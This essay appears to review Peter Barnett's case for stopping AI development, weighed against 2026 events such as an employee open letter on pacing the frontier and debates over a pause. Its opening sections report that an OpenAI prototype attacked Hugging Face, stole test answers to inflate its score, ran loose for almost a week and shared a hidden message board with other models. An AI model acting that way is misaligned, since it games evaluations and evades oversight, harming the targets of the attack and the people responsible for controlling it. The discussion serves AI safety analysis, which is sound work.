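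An OpenAI spokesperson called this "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers. In a later update, which Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reproduces, OpenAI said the unreleased model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It said it had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access.

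That account fits Barnett and Thiergart's warning that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could itself lead to a loss of control. But they had feared something worse, such as a model copying itself to an unmonitored server. OpenAI was still able to shut this one down.

The attack also shows a conflict in their advice. They want testers to use the best available scaffolding and models without safety training, because weaker tests miss abilities. Such tests are also more dangerous if the model gets out. The layered security they recommend partly addresses this, but it means a company should secure its test environment before it tests the model's abilities.

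The attack provides much less evidence about sandbagging, because the model did not hide its skill and went to extraordinary lengths to get a good score. If nobody had noticed that it stole the answers, its score would have been worthless as a measure of the skills in the test, but the theft itself showed a more serious ability to attack real systems.

Later accounts make their case for outside auditors look stronger. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that people learned only in August that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied, and they link to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They are Barnett's colleagues at MIRI, so they are not neutral, but according to Astral Codex Ten, Reuters had also reported that the AI was loose for almost a week before anyone caught it.

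Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had paused training after the attack, which is the kind of response Barnett and Thiergart wanted companies to commit to in advance. But Astral Codex Ten points out that he did not say whether the pause covered one model or all of them. Without knowing that, outsiders could not have checked the pause. They would also have needed to know what OpenAI had to show before resuming training.

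## What he says to other AI safety researchers

### The call to reorient

Barnett's most direct appeal to colleagues in AI safety and effective altruism is the quick take in which he tells them to "reorient now towards stopping continued AI capabilities escalation". It is only five paragraphs long, but he makes four claims in it, and a reader could accept some without the others:

- People in the field have been unwilling to say plainly that the situation is "disgustingly dangerous" and that AI development has to stop, largely because they deferred to high-status people who did not want to seem extreme.
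- Nobody has a plan that would make things better while capabilities keep growing at the current rate.
- The world can stop first and work out the full plan afterwards.
- All this will become increasingly obvious, and people will wish they had changed course earlier.

He probably wrote it by mid-December 2024. The peterbarnett profile runs from newest to oldest and lists it directly below a comment in which he shared an Anthropic announcement of 17 December. That would place it close in time to his two papers with Thiergart, where the advice was much milder, such as giving independent auditors better access to models.

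### Deference, and his own earlier caution

Barnett names none of the high-status people and gives no examples of anyone deferring to them. Arguments on the EA Forum support him a little. In one, two users who disagreed about a pause argued over what Carl Shulman, a researcher many effective altruists respect, thought of the idea. One cited him as an opponent, and the other, who favoured a pause, replied that Shulman had since explained in a message that he had meant only unilateral pauses. People who argue about a colleague's position probably give some weight to his standing as well as his reasons.

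But Shulman thought a pause would achieve much more later, when AI was more dangerous, and that a voluntary early pause might use up the chance of a later one. He said he might see a binding agreement among the great powers differently. Someone who found these reasons convincing in 2024 would also have declined to call for a stop, without deferring to anybody.

Barnett himself had worried about how advocacy would look. Around January 2024, AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme for newcomers, appealed for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Barnett supported the programme on balance. He had taken part in 2021, when his own understanding was "pretty dumb in hindsight". His main concern was a group of projects under one organiser, Remmelt Ellen, who believes that nobody can make AGI safe and wants to stop AI progress. Barnett feared that the advocacy projects would make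 AI safety people "seem crazy, uninformed, or careless", and that newcomers might not realise how fringe such views were. He suggested first studying how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data, and only then trying to build a coalition to do it.

Ellen answered that he had scoped each project carefully. For example, one team would support creative professionals in lawsuits under existing law, and another would assess possible campaigns aimed at Congress without running them. He conceded that he had explained his own theory badly in earlier posts because he hadn't considered readers' perspectives. Barnett accepted that Ellen would probably be more careful in future but remained "fairly worried about advocacy done poorly", though he said people should be free to do it.

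Within about a year, Barnett was criticising the field for its reluctance to seem extreme. This is compatible with his objection to Ellen if he was objecting to careless argument, as his request for more research first suggests. But he had also treated a view's strangeness as a reason not to promote it to newcomers, which is close to the reluctance he later criticised.

He had also been more hopeful about influence inside the companies. On 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Barnett wrote on the forum that it seemed "pretty good" to have safety-focused people with some influence over the company. He worried that Altman would either found a less careful rival or return and remove them from the board. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Barnett does not mention the episode in the quick take, so it may have had nothing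 to do with his call to stop.

### Stopping before there is a plan

AI companies had safety plans in 2024, and Barnett knew this because he had written about them. So his claim that there is "no plan" must mean that none of those plans would work. Many of his colleagues would dispute that, or would say that the field doesn't need a single plan.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, is among them. In a forum comment after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he put the risk of an AI takeover that ends or permanently ruins humanity's future at 1 to 40 per cent. He called for an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, pursuing many technical and political measures that each help somewhat, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. A reader replied that such measures would not bring the risk below 50 per cent, let alone to a comfortable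 0.1 per cent. They disagree about both how well the measures would work and how much risk is acceptable before going ahead.

MacAskill and Barnett also disagree about timing. Barnett wants a stop "as soon as possible". MacAskill was unsure whether faster or slower development would be better at that point, but leaned slightly towards faster. He reasoned that if powerful AI arrives while chips are scarcer, AI systems that improve their own software will run short of hardware sooner, making the most dangerous period more gradual. Society would also recognise the problem earlier. Faster development is better only if making the dangerous period more gradual is worth more than the preparation time lost before it, and MacAskill did not claim to be confident of that.

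Barnett tells people who want a plan first that a stop only has to get the world out of "imminent danger", after which everyone can think. That is reasonable for alignment, since a person can stop driving towards a cliff without knowing another route. But a stop needs its own plan for deciding which work counts as dangerous and checking that rivals have stopped too. Barnett and his co-authors spent much of 2025 on those questions, and in proposing to build an Off Switch before a Halt, they concede that governments cannot simply stop on request.

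### The prediction against the events of 2026

Barnett gave no date or measure for his prediction that the case for stopping would become "increasingly obvious". He was more specific about the regret he expected people to feel. They would think they should have changed course earlier "given the information they had at the time", so regret based only on what they learned later would not match his prediction.

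Support for being able to slow AI development has grown. In June 2026 Anthropic supported being able to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, had mostly written about making AI safe before he turned to restraint in the tenth essay of his series, where he calls the basic case for its importance "obvious". The Internet Governance Project, a research group, criticised Anthropic's statement in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), which disputes the idea that AI that improves its own software will become autonomous and all-powerful.

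In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need to "buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The newsletter writer Zvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stresses that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown now.

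Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. An early count that Zvi quotes found 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4 per cent of their combined staff as estimated from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Estimated staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
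| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The signatories disagreed widely about stopping. Leo Gao, who had mentored Barnett at MATS and now works at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan for one.

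Zvi thinks the wording made this breadth possible. The drafters wrote about "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and did not spell out the threat to human survival. Barnett's colleague Soares complained about this. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone on it, the authorities would close it. Its engineers, he said, would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes. Soares was speaking for himself, but the letter is also much less direct than Barnett had asked for.

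The letter doesn't show whether deference had kept people quiet. Prominent people and many others signed it, as one would expect if Barnett's explanation were right. But the request was also mild enough for people who oppose a stop to sign, which alone could explain much of the support.

Events in 2026 suggest Barnett was right about the direction opinion was moving. Inside the companies building frontier models, it has become respectable to say that we need a way to slow down, though not to say, as Barnett does, that development should stop now. Peter Wildeford, who follows AI policy closely, thought the letter sounded almost like "a call for help", but he also said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now. Campaigners at PauseAI do want to, and in *Into the endgame* they were still telling the AI safety community to "GET IT TOGETHER". They also called empirical alignment research a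 complete failure that gives companies cover, which Barnett did not do in his quick take.

The evidence for the regret he predicted is weaker, because many people seem to have changed their minds after learning something that nobody outside OpenAI could have known in 2024. Before the attack on Hugging Face, Zvi would have opposed forcing companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt. In August, Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reported that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI had supervised its models. For months, the company had trained models that shared what amounted to a message board, and it noticed only after the attack.

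One person who welcomed the letter used to think that slowing down was pointless, and still thought a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind because AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew so much that six extra months had become valuable. His view implies that people who waited were right to do so.

The case for regretting the lack of preparation is stronger. Anyone could have seen in 2024 that inspections and agreements between rival powers take years to arrange, and in July 2026 the employees wrote that the world still lacked the tools. An earlier start would have helped even people who were unsure whether they would ever use those tools. But Barnett had asked for a stop, which required more trust in a forecast, since he and Gillen had granted that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously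 capable.

### Defending the book

Barnett also recommended the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to other researchers in an EA Forum post on 12 August 2025, *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (peterbarnett, 2025). He disclosed that he worked at MIRI and said he was writing in a personal capacity. He called the book by far the best explanation of existential risk from AI that he had read. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's other writing but understood why some people found it "off-putting or arrogant", and he thought the book was more measured. He asked people to buy only copies that somebody would read.

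The next day a reader called niplav asked whether the book would offer anything to someone who already knew MIRI's work and its critics, such as a better defence of the analogy between evolution and AI training, or of MIRI's view that AI cannot be left to solve alignment. Barnett said the book mainly made the arguments clearer, with some new framings. He did not expect it to convince the sceptics niplav had listed, "Pope, Belrose, Turner, Barnett, Thornley, 1a3orn" (niplav later confirmed that this was "the other Barnett"). But he guessed that many people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, would endorse the book as a good summary. Niplav thanked him for the answer.

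His guess about endorsements was fairly accurate in at least one case. Zvi reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, liked the book far more than he had expected. Shlegeris called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic misalignment argument for a general audience. He also thought the book left out critical counterarguments, and said he would tell people to skip the third part, which contains the policy proposals. That is a serious reservation for Barnett's purposes, because those proposals include the call for a halt.

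MacAskill was less impressed. He had expected simplification but still found the arguments weaker than he had hoped. Barnett's point that the book is for newcomers addresses some of that criticism, since nobody should expect every technical reply in a short popular book. But it doesn't address MacAskill's worry that newcomers might neglect easier improvements, accept a dangerous centralisation of AI development, or give up because a decades-long ban seems impossible. He recalled someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety but who took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, and dismissed it as a dumb idea. MacAskill suspected that an earlier article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was to blame.

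That story is only one case, and MacAskill was guessing at the cause. He was agnostic about whether the book's message did more good than harm overall. But the story describes a real drawback of the bluntness Barnett recommends. MacAskill also said he knew of nobody who put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it. Barnett and his co-authors come close to making that case in their draft treaty, where they argue that even a 10 per cent risk would justify a halt. They need to persuade people like MacAskill only that his many smaller measures would leave too much of the risk in place, not that doom is nearly certain.

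Barnett and MacAskill want similar things after the danger has passed. In his quick takes Barnett says he is "very into the Long Reflection", an idea MacAskill helped to develop, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time to decide what future it wants. Barnett worries that people will shy away from ambitious visions of that future, and he names Forethought, where MacAskill works. This resembles his complaint in the call to stop that people hold back what they believe because it sounds extreme. He suggests that people who want to optimise their share of the universe for flourishing should do so fully, while others use theirs as they like, under rules against extreme suffering. A compromise applied everywhere might disappoint both groups by producing a universe that is strange to most people and still far from the best one.
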